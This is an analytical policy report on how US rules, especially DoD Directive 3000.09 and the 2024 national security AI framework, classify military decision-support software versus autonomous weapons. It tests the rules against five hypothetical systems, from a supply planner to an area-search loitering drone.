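# Where policy draws the line between military support AI and autonomous weapons

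## What separates a support system from a weapon?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for work ranging from forecasting ammunition demand to steering a missile in its last seconds of flight. Some of this software advises people, while some is built into a weapon and controls what the weapon hits. Most special rules on military autonomy apply only to weapons, so the rules a system must follow depend largely on whether it is classified as a support system or a weapon.

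A decision-support system is software that gives commanders or analysts information, predictions or recommendations, including proposed targets. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees, while current ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of an AI-enabled version: it takes in data of all kinds, generates insights for particular users, lets them build their own displays, shares its knowledge base, connects directly to other military systems, and automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision. The last two functions go beyond what the word "support" suggests.

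An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Engagement is the use of force against a selected target. Support autonomy is AI that plans, analyses, predicts or recommends for a military but does not itself apply force. The term is descriptive and has no legal standing. Weapon autonomy is the ability of a weapon system to carry out targeting functions, especially selecting and engaging targets, without further human action.

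### The kill chain

The kill chain is soldiers' term for the steps from finding a possible target to assessing the result of a strike. US joint forces count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* presents these alongside the shorter cycle that US Army brigades and divisions use: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The Army cycle starts earlier, with staff setting priorities before any sensor detects anything. The six-step version is easier to follow with a single example, such as a tank parked under trees.

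To find the tank, a force needs some sign of it, such as a warm engine on thermal video or an intercepted radio call. Sensors now collect more data than analysts can look through, and AI does much of the sorting. Palantir, a US software company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data with social media posts, and can alert users when a condition they set is met. Wood and colleagues caution that press coverage of Palantir's products often repeats the company's marketing. Fixing the tank means establishing exactly where and what it is, and software can compare sources to do this. Tracking means following the tank as it moves, which computer vision can do from one video frame to the next.

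At the target step, staff decide whether to strike the tank, how urgently, and with what. This step involves most of the legal judgment, and the use of AI in it is growing. The Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Specialists disagree about how much of the step software can handle. The Modern War Institute article predicts that optimisation algorithms will refine the pairing of weapons with targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing about air campaigns, doubt that AI tools can reliably choose the weapon for each target and would leave that choice to experienced planners. They think the tools are ideal for the next job, allocating aircraft and scheduling missions.

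Engagement is the strike itself. AI used at this stage is usually built into the munition. It may guide a drone only through the final stretch after the operator's radio link fails, control the whole attack, or coordinate a swarm. During assessment, analysts judge whether the strike worked, increasingly with software that helps interpret imagery, and their findings inform the next list of targets. Logistics runs alongside these steps and supplies the ammunition that strikes require.

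*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published targeting doctrines into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets, executing the mission, and assessing it. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase, while support systems work across several phases. Force is also used during execution, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three phases, so a rule that covers only the moment of attack will miss some of what led to it.

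### Loops and legal duties

Writers often describe military autonomy by where the human stands relative to a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the common phrases to US policy. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

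In practice, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are looser terms than their definitions suggest. The Modern War Institute article argues that commanders should remain "the final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop decision-making, but an operator who only watches and can halt a weapon does not decide on each strike. The terms were also developed for weapons. They are of little use for describing support software, because software that only recommends has a human in the loop by definition, no matter how carefully that person checks the recommendation.

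The law of war does not depend on these phrases. Three of its duties matter most for targeting:

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
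- Precaution: they must take all feasible steps to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

These duties belong to what GCSP's *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* calls the law of targeting, the rules on selecting and attacking people and objects in war. They bind the people who plan and order attacks, with or without software, and they limit which software those people can use. The Modern War Institute article treats methods that cannot explain their output as a "legal showstopper", since a commander has to justify necessity and proportionality. It reports that random forests and generative adversarial networks were rejected for this reason. Yet it also recommends deep learning for recognising targets, although deep learning is hardly easier to explain. The unstated assumption may be that an analyst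 can check a detection by looking at the picture, but nobody can check a judgment of military advantage that way.

### Five test systems

Rules are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The five below are hypothetical, but each resembles something a military has fielded or researchers have proposed.

The supply planner routes ammunition to artillery units. It forecasts demand from planned targets and the pace of operations, collects stock reports, drafts an order, and plots truck routes that avoid threatened roads. An officer reviews the plan and sends it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco sketch a similar tool for the US Army. Units there now report their stocks and their needs for up to 72 hours ahead in documents with a reputation for gaps and errors. The planner uses the list of planned targets but adds nothing to it. If it fails, a battery can run out of shells or a convoy can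 take a dangerous road.

The image detector scans drone and satellite pictures and draws a box around anything it classifies as a vehicle, with a label and a confidence score. It does not rate the vehicle's importance or recommend any action; an analyst sees the box and decides what to do next. Its typical errors are well known: a model trained on European or winter scenes may miss tanks in a desert, one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones, and either may assign high confidence to a wrong label.

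The target ranker combines those detections with intercepted signals and intelligence reports. It produces a list of proposed strikes, each with a location, a priority, and a suggested unit and weapon. An officer approves or rejects each entry. When the officer approves one, the software sends the target data and a fire order to the artillery unit without anyone having to retype them. The Army's Maven Smart System has this kind of link, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. In an early live-fire trial at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, according to an account on the site OODA Loop, a program picked out a decommissioned tank, its human supervisors confirmed the choice, and the system sent a rocket launcher the message to fire.

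The operator-assigned drone carries a warhead. Its operator watches the video feed, picks out one vehicle and commits the drone to it. Onboard guidance then follows that vehicle to impact, even if jamming cuts the radio link, but cannot switch to another vehicle. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target to dive on), worked roughly this way.

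The area-search drone also carries a warhead. Its operator sets an area on the map, a time limit and a model of tank, then launches it without picking a particular vehicle. When the onboard classifier finds a match, the drone attacks without anyone watching or confirming the target. Its crew uses it to hunt for enemy armour, not to defend a base. They know beforehand what type of target it will hit, but not which tank or what will be next to it. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and attack radar emitters in a similar way since the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition.

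The same software could be used in several of these systems. For example, the image detector's model might run on an analyst's workstation, provide input to the ranker, and run on the area-search drone.

### Three ways to draw the line

A rule can draw the line based on what an object is. Directive 3000.09 does this in part by excluding unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. This approach is practical because officials can usually tell whether something carries a warhead before anyone has used it. It is harder to apply when software and weapons share a network. According to the Just Security article, individual weapons may become parts of a larger mesh of connected platforms, and the autonomy might then no longer lie mainly in the weapon.

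A rule can instead be based on function and cover any system that selects and engages targets without a person. US policy combines this approach with the object test. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication. UN talks on autonomous weapons have likewise mostly avoided treating AI as essential, and some classifications even include landmines. A functional rule therefore stays relevant as technology changes, but it is harder to apply to a machine that can work in more than one way. Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, able to intervene while the drone carries out the mission. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each engagement. If both descriptions are accurate, the drone's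 category depends on standing orders and settings, and inspecting the hardware would reveal little about it.

The remaining option is to look at who uses a system and for what. Wood and colleagues lend this some support, arguing that it is rarely possible to tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, for example, point out that planning an air campaign resembles parcel delivery, with bases as warehouses, bombs as packages and targets as addresses, and that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve such problems every day. The same family of scheduling algorithms could route parcels, shells or air strikes, so only a rule about use can separate them. But applying such a rule requires facts about users and their intentions, which a seller may not have and which can change after the sale.

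Applied to the five systems, the approaches give different answers:

| System | Is it a weapon? | Does it select and engage without a person? | Does a military use it to choose or strike targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planner | No | No | No |
| Image detector | No | No | Depends on who receives its output |
| Target ranker | No, unless it and the launcher count as one system | It proposes; an officer approves | Yes |
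| Operator-assigned drone | Yes | It engages but does not select | Yes |
| Area-search drone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why the target ranker is the hard case

All three approaches treat the supply planner and the area-search drone consistently, but the target ranker is hard to classify. It contains no explosive and formally engages nothing. Yet if target selection means identifying a target for engagement, the ranker does most of the identifying, and the officer may do little more than agree.

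There is a real argument for treating the ranker as a support system. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a vehicle can attack it directly, while a support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun draw this contrast between direct and indirect risk, as does a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An officer with the ranker's list can check the original imagery, call another unit or refuse, but has none of these options once the area-search drone has left.

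The contrast matters less if the officer does none of those things. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn the human into a passive approver, and that the way forces deploy the two kinds of system can blur the distinction between them. The ranker also influences decisions through what it leaves out, because an officer can reject a bad entry but is unlikely to notice the absence of a vehicle that the software ranked too low to display. It can also supply targets to every artillery unit on its network, whereas the area-search drone has only one warhead. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the US think tank IAPS, predicts that tools built on the most advanced general-purpose models will work with increasing autonomy, which would leave even more of the preparation to the machine.

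Suppose two headquarters run identical copies of the ranker. In one, an officer spends twenty minutes on each entry, with the imagery open and a lawyer in the room. In the other, an officer clears the whole list in twenty minutes. The object, its formal function and its military purpose are the same in both places, so both copies get the same classification under all three approaches.

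## How does Directive 3000.09 classify weapons?

Directive 3000.09 treats those two headquarters alike and probably applies to neither. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of this internal Pentagon policy in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a rewrite in January 2023. The policy sets out which weapons need extra scrutiny before the department develops or fields them. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) stresses that it neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon. Kahn thinks Human Rights Watch was wrong to describe the 2012 version as a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and that some Pentagon leaders were wrong to see it as a bureaucratic barrier to building them.

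On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. No revised text was publicly known by December 2, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The department may have issued a revision without publicising it, in which case some details below are out of date.

### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. Its glossary includes operator-supervised weapons in this category. These are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but they need no input to continue. A ship's missile defence that fires by itself while a sailor watches, ready to override it, is therefore an autonomous weapon system under the directive. The Congressional Research Service contrasts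 supervised weapons with autonomous ones, which can obscure this overlap.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition depends on how the weapon is meant to be used, whereas the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. A drone that can pick its own targets, but whose users always pick for it, therefore fits both definitions. Noah Tan points out in Just Security that only doctrine and policy now keep some weapons in the semi-autonomous category.

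The 2023 rewrite narrowed this gap. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the extra review only if its developers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original directive, comments on the new text line by line in *NOTEWORTHY*. He takes the change to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, and mentions the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defence as weapons with several modes. The test works well for a weapon with a clearly labelled autonomous mode. It is less useful for software that could run unattended but whose maker has never offered that as a mode, because it still depends on the developers' intention.

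The semi-autonomous category is also broader than its name suggests. The weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to an operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator controls the decision to select. The wording on prioritising covers only targets the operator has already selected, but the list of functions is open-ended, and a machine that cues ten vehicles to an operator has to show them in some order. A weapon can therefore do nearly all the work that leads up to the operator's choice. The directive requires an interface that supports "informed and appropriate decisions", but it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not require the operator to look at the original imagery.

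Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only selected targets will be within the seeker's view when it activates. A crew can meet this condition easily when firing at one warship in open ocean, but would find it much harder with the same missile in a strait full of shipping. For these missiles, the category depends on how people use the weapon, so an inspector could not determine it by examining the missile alone.

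The larger definitions rely on two smaller ones, for "target selection" and "specific target group". The definition of target selection depends on the words "for engagement", because the semi-autonomous list also lets a machine identify "potential targets". The machine may do the same thing in both cases, such as draw a box around a vehicle, but the operator's decision to strike turns a potential target into a selected one. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. This definition was new in 2023, after years of confusion about the phrase. Scharre considers it the most significant clarification in the document because it settles how much freedom a weapon can have before it counts as autonomous.

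The directive's classification does not depend on whether a weapon uses AI. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the definitions do not mention machine learning. The Harpy, which loiters for up to nine hours and attacks radars that match a stored library, counts as autonomous even though it uses conventional software. Using AI to optimise a hypersonic missile's flight path would not make the missile autonomous under the directive, because it would be choosing a path rather than a target.

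### What the directive excludes

Paragraph 1.1.b takes seven things out of the directive's scope:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew and however autonomous
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems"

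Unguided shells and wire-guided missiles have too little autonomy to raise the question of whether they are autonomous weapons. A mine, however, explodes under whatever sets it off, with no operator choosing the victim, so a purely functional test might well count it as one. The directive has excluded cyberspace capabilities since 2012. In 2023, the Pentagon said that its update left this unchanged and that a number of other policies applied (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

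The exclusion of unarmed platforms matters more for support autonomy. Scharre gives the example of an unarmed surveillance drone. Such a drone could search a valley, recognise a tank and radio its position to a missile battery without coming under the directive, even if the battery's missiles did.

The last exclusion on the list was not in the Department of Defense's 2012 text. It gives developers of planning and analysis software a sentence to cite, although a policy on weapon systems never covered anything else. How much software it excludes depends on the definition of "weapon system". The directive's glossary does not define the term and refers readers to the DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms.

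### Could targeting software be part of a weapon system?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces the Dictionary's definition in its glossary entry *Weapons System*. A weapon system is one or more weapons with "all related equipment" and the supplies, services, people and delivery vehicles needed to make it self-sufficient. NIST quotes the definition from one of its own publications, not directly from the Dictionary, and the Pentagon's current entry may differ.

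"Related equipment" is broad enough to include software. Most people would count the radar and computers that direct Patriot missiles as part of the Patriot system. The target ranker resembles those computers in one respect, since it sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery once an officer approves an entry. If a fire-control computer on a launcher is part of the weapon system, there is no obvious reason to exclude a program that does some of the same work from a headquarters.

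The end of the definition suggests that the ranker is not part of the weapon system. Equipment belongs to the system if the weapon requires it for self-sufficiency, and a howitzer crew can fire without the ranker, using coordinates that a forward observer reads out over the radio. The ranker also serves every artillery unit on its network, so counting it would make one program a component of many weapon systems. A very broad reading of the definition would also leave the new exclusion with almost nothing to exclude, because maps, weather forecasts and fuel stocks all relate to weapons in some way.

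The narrow reading seems better for a ranker that units can do without. But if a force buys launchers that accept fire orders only from the ranker, those launchers require the software, and it would be hard to explain why it was not part of the weapon system. The directive does not address either arrangement. A programme office unsure whether a weapon needs senior approval can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of Pentagon staff that the 2023 text created, though the group only advises.

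Including the ranker would not trigger senior review either. An officer approves each target, so the ranker and the guns together would make a semi-autonomous weapon system, which needs no such review. The directive's general requirements would still apply: realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, data sources that the relevant staff can audit, an interface that trained operators readily understand, and a legal review. For a ranker, these may be more useful than senior review, since its likely faults are bad data and an interface that encourages people to approve targets without checking them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes going further and treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

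### The senior review

Every weapon the directive covers must go through testing and legal checks. The senior review is an additional approval by top officials, and most of the argument about the directive concerns who has to get it. The 2023 text includes a flow chart with four questions, and a yes to any of them sends the weapon back to the ordinary acquisition process:

- Does an earlier senior approval already cover the system, or do its developers intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
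- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel, to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against materiel?

Materiel means military equipment rather than people, although an aircraft or vehicle that counts as materiel may have people inside. The exemptions for defence exist because some attacks come too fast, or with too many missiles at once, for a person to approve each shot. The 2012 version covered only weapons on the same base or vessel as the people they defended, where someone could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The current version, from 2023, also covers weapons elsewhere on a network and weapons that protect uncrewed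 craft. Scharre noticed that the limit to time-critical or saturation attacks applies when the weapon is defending people, but not when it is defending an uncrewed vehicle. On a literal reading, a supervised gun on a robot boat could fire on a single slow vessel without senior officials ever having reviewed the gun.

If the answer to all four questions is no, the weapon needs two approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both. The under secretary for research and engineering also signs the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment also signs the second. Formal development starts fairly late, at Milestone B in major programmes and after the preliminary design review in others, so engineers can do a good deal of early work before anyone reviews it. Fielding includes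 putting a prototype into operational use.

| Subject | What reviewers verify before development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate judgment in the planned use | Demonstrations show that equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and place | The weapon finishes within the intended limits, stops, or obtains operator input | No separate item |
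| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changed conditions |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the interface is clear |
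| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The directive's requirements are wide-ranging but contain no numbers. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and its glossary says this does not mean never engaging targets. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

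Outsiders also know very little about how the review works in practice. Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had tried to get a weapon through it, and Kahn found no evidence in March 2023 that any had. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, from June 2026, describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Public sources therefore don't show whether the review screens weapons well or mainly discourages people from proposing them.

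Software updates complicate the review process because they can change an approved weapon a great deal without changing its hardware. In 2022 Allen worried that every retraining of a machine-learning model might trigger a new review, which could make an already difficult process impossible to complete. He suggested that reviewers instead approve the process for retraining and testing, and specify which new features would require another review. The 2023 directive takes a somewhat different approach. It requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside what reviewers approved. Someone still has to judge whether a retrained model differs that much. An old weapon that gains autonomy through an upgrade also needs a review, unless an exemption applies.

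The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls this an escape clause, and the 2023 version made it easier to use. Under the 2012 version, three officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of four can. The 2012 version also stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that sentence, although another paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they acquire. The waiver provision does not mention that paragraph.

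### The five test systems under the directive

| System | Category | Covered by the directive? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planner | Not a weapon system | No | No |
| Image detector | Depends on where it runs | Only as part of a weapon | Only as part of an autonomous weapon |
| Target ranker | Probably not a weapon system | Probably not | No, even if covered |
| Operator-assigned drone | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
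| Area-search drone | Autonomous | Yes | Yes, twice |

The supply planner is the simplest case, and its use of the list of planned targets doesn't change its classification. The image detector's classification depends on where it is installed. The directive doesn't cover the model on an analyst's workstation, but inside the area-search drone the same model is part of a weapon system, and reviewers must be satisfied that it works against an enemy who uses decoys and camouflage. The directive wouldn't require anyone to share the results of those tests with the analysts using the workstation version.

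The operator-assigned drone is semi-autonomous because its operator picks the vehicle and the guidance only follows it. Jamming does not change this, since the drone cannot switch to another target. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed so that it would not start selecting new targets after losing communications. The 2023 text drops this rule. The practical loss is probably small, because a drone deliberately built to behave that way would now have an autonomous mode and need a senior review. But whether a drone that behaves that way needs the review now depends on its builders' intentions, whereas the 2012 text set a clear design rule.

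The area-search drone qualifies for none of the directive's exemptions. Its operator gives it a model of tank to find, which is almost word for word the directive's example of what is not a specific target group. Adding an operator who could stop the drone would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence, and this crew is looking for targets to attack. In the review, the drone's time limit and map boundary would count in its favour. It would be harder to show how its design accounts for a bus parked beside the tank, since nobody is watching when it attacks.

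### A formation that scatters

Tan tests the definition of a specific target group with a case the directive does not address. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Tan writes that it is uncertain whether the swarm may now search for them individually.

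Suppose an officer chooses a particular formation of ten tanks as the target for a drone swarm. That choice plainly makes the swarm semi-autonomous at launch. What it may do after the tanks scatter depends on exactly what the officer selected. If the officer selected those ten vehicles, the drones may follow them wherever they go, provided they can tell them from any others. They could do so if they had kept every tank in view since the officer's decision, but not if they arrived later with a classifier for that model of tank. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, and a circle of that radius has an area of about 314 square kilometres. Searching that area for anything that matches the classifier means searching for a type of target, which the definition of semi-autonomous rules out.

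If the officer selected the formation itself, the swarm has no target left, because the formation no longer exists. A commander might instead say that the target was any tank inside a box on the map. Tan doubts that such a boundary is enough, because the search would arguably still break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. The definition does not help the commander either, because it concerns discrete groups and does not mention areas.

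Another part of the directive partly answers this by requiring covered weapons to complete their engagements within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input, so the swarm should break off or ask an operator for input. The brigade could reply that its commander always intended to destroy those tanks, whether or not they scattered, and the directive does not limit how old a target selection can be or how broadly an intention can be interpreted. Tan adds that if the drones then broke the law of war, it would be unclear whether and how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

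The designers face this problem before the brigade does, because they must program what the drones do when the formation breaks up. If the drones abandon the attack, the swarm stays semi-autonomous. If they search for individual tanks guided only by a classifier, the designers have arguably built an autonomous mode, and the swarm needs senior approval before formal development begins.

### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

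Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons, sets out how to get them approved, and exempts some of them from senior review. It does not state that a human operator is always in the loop, though many people believe it does, including some who work for the Pentagon. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, according to the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

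In 2021, some military officers already believed, mistakenly, that Pentagon policy required a human in the loop. Allen collected two examples. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, thought it required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human. Allen replied that neither requirement existed and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. Pelini's mistake was the more surprising because the directive expressly allowed supervised autonomy without senior review for defence against drones.

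Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Service, the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. An officer who sends the area-search drone into a stretch of desert known to contain only enemy armour might meet the standard without seeing any of the tanks it hits.

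The official's remark would mislead anyone who relied on it as an account of the rule. A legislator who believed it might see no need for a law on the subject. A charitable reader could take the remark as a description of practice, since a person does decide to launch every weapon. Tan does not know of any reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, or of any official statement that it has not.

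### What Congress gets to see

Congress requires reports on the directive and the weapons it covers, but it has not written the directive's categories into a ban or a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and the reasons for it. The 2025 act requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through the end of 2029, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. The section that requires this notice also adds legal reviews to the annual report, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

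These provisions give the committees some of the information about the review that the public lacks, but they apply only to systems that the directive covers. The department would have to notify Congress if it granted a waiver for the area-search drone, but not if it connected the target ranker to every artillery unit in the Army, unless it treated the ranker as part of a weapon system. A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

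### The 2026 order to revise it

The order came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In one sentence, it calls for the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, so that the policy keeps up with AI, respects the chain of command and fits the memorandum's wider aims. Those aims are in tension, since they include both accelerating adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensuring that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not specify which definitions or exemptions should change.

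A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also suggested that adversaries might trigger such incidents to turn host countries against American bases. He asked for answers to six questions by June 26, including whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. NOTUS reported later that month that he had not heard back.

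One of Gallego's questions was how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The 2023 text does not cover such recommendations, and the department could give that as its answer. Tan wants the revision to address decision support too. He cites Scale AI, which promotes what it calls agentic warfare, in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step tasks. He finds it unclear how the directive would classify these agents.

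Michael Horowitz, who led the work on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work. Soldiers have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, but this gives less assurance about errors that harm people on the other side, or about software that nobody classifies as a weapon.

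The Pentagon is reorganising around the weapons the directive covers. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. Its mission includes building uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". The 2023 text of the directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. The new combatant command would probably need to be added to that list if it developed its own weapons.

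## Which rules cover military AI that is not a weapon?

A mix of ethical principles, testing rules and security policy covers military AI that falls outside Directive 3000.09, including the supply planner, the image detector on an analyst's workstation and probably the target ranker. Much of that mix changed in 2026. The law of war still binds the officers who act on the software's output, but it gives programme managers little guidance on how to build or test the software.

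### The 2020 ethical principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, covering combat and non-combat uses alike:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: staff understand the technology, and auditors can inspect its methods, data sources and documentation.
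- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check it against those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that causes them.

An officer using the target ranker could cite the third principle when asking why a particular truck is at the top of the list. But the principles specify no error rates, and nobody has to sign off on support software like the ranker before it goes into use. For autonomous weapons, senior reviewers must first confirm that the developers have plans to follow the principles.

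The principles appear to still be in force, since no public order has withdrawn them and the 2023 directive relies on them. But their position has weakened. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI adoption, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" largely as avoiding models with ideological tuning or vendor restrictions on lawful military use. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, then directed the department to align all its relevant policies with the new approach once further guidance was issued. The principle on bias looks the most vulnerable, since the administration objects to much of what earlier officials did about bias.

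### The 2024 framework

For about a year, support software had something closer to its own directive. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, and a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the details. The framework applied to AI used as part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, commanding forces and handling classified information. It left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

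The framework's most important prohibition for targeting covered estimates of collateral damage and casualties before a strike, including whether non-combatants were present. Agencies could not use AI for these estimates unless it had been rigorously tested and the trained people responsible for them oversaw its use. The wording closely follows the "reliable" and "responsible" principles of 2020, but a unit that skipped the tests would have been using AI for a prohibited purpose, where before it would only have fallen short of a principle. The framework also prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a clear enough warning to the reader.

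A second tier, "high-impact" uses, required safeguards. An AI use was high-impact if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to safety, human rights or national security, among other things. The framework's examples included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. The list did not include ranking vehicles for artillery, but it was not exhaustive, and the ranker would have met the general definition wherever officers mostly followed its rankings.

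Under that definition, the two headquarters could have been classified differently even though their ranking systems are identical. The officer who approves the whole list at once is using it as a principal basis for the strikes, while the one who checks every entry against the imagery can plausibly claim to rely on other evidence. Agencies had to classify each planned or existing use, so the result would have depended on whether anyone told the classifiers how officers used the list.

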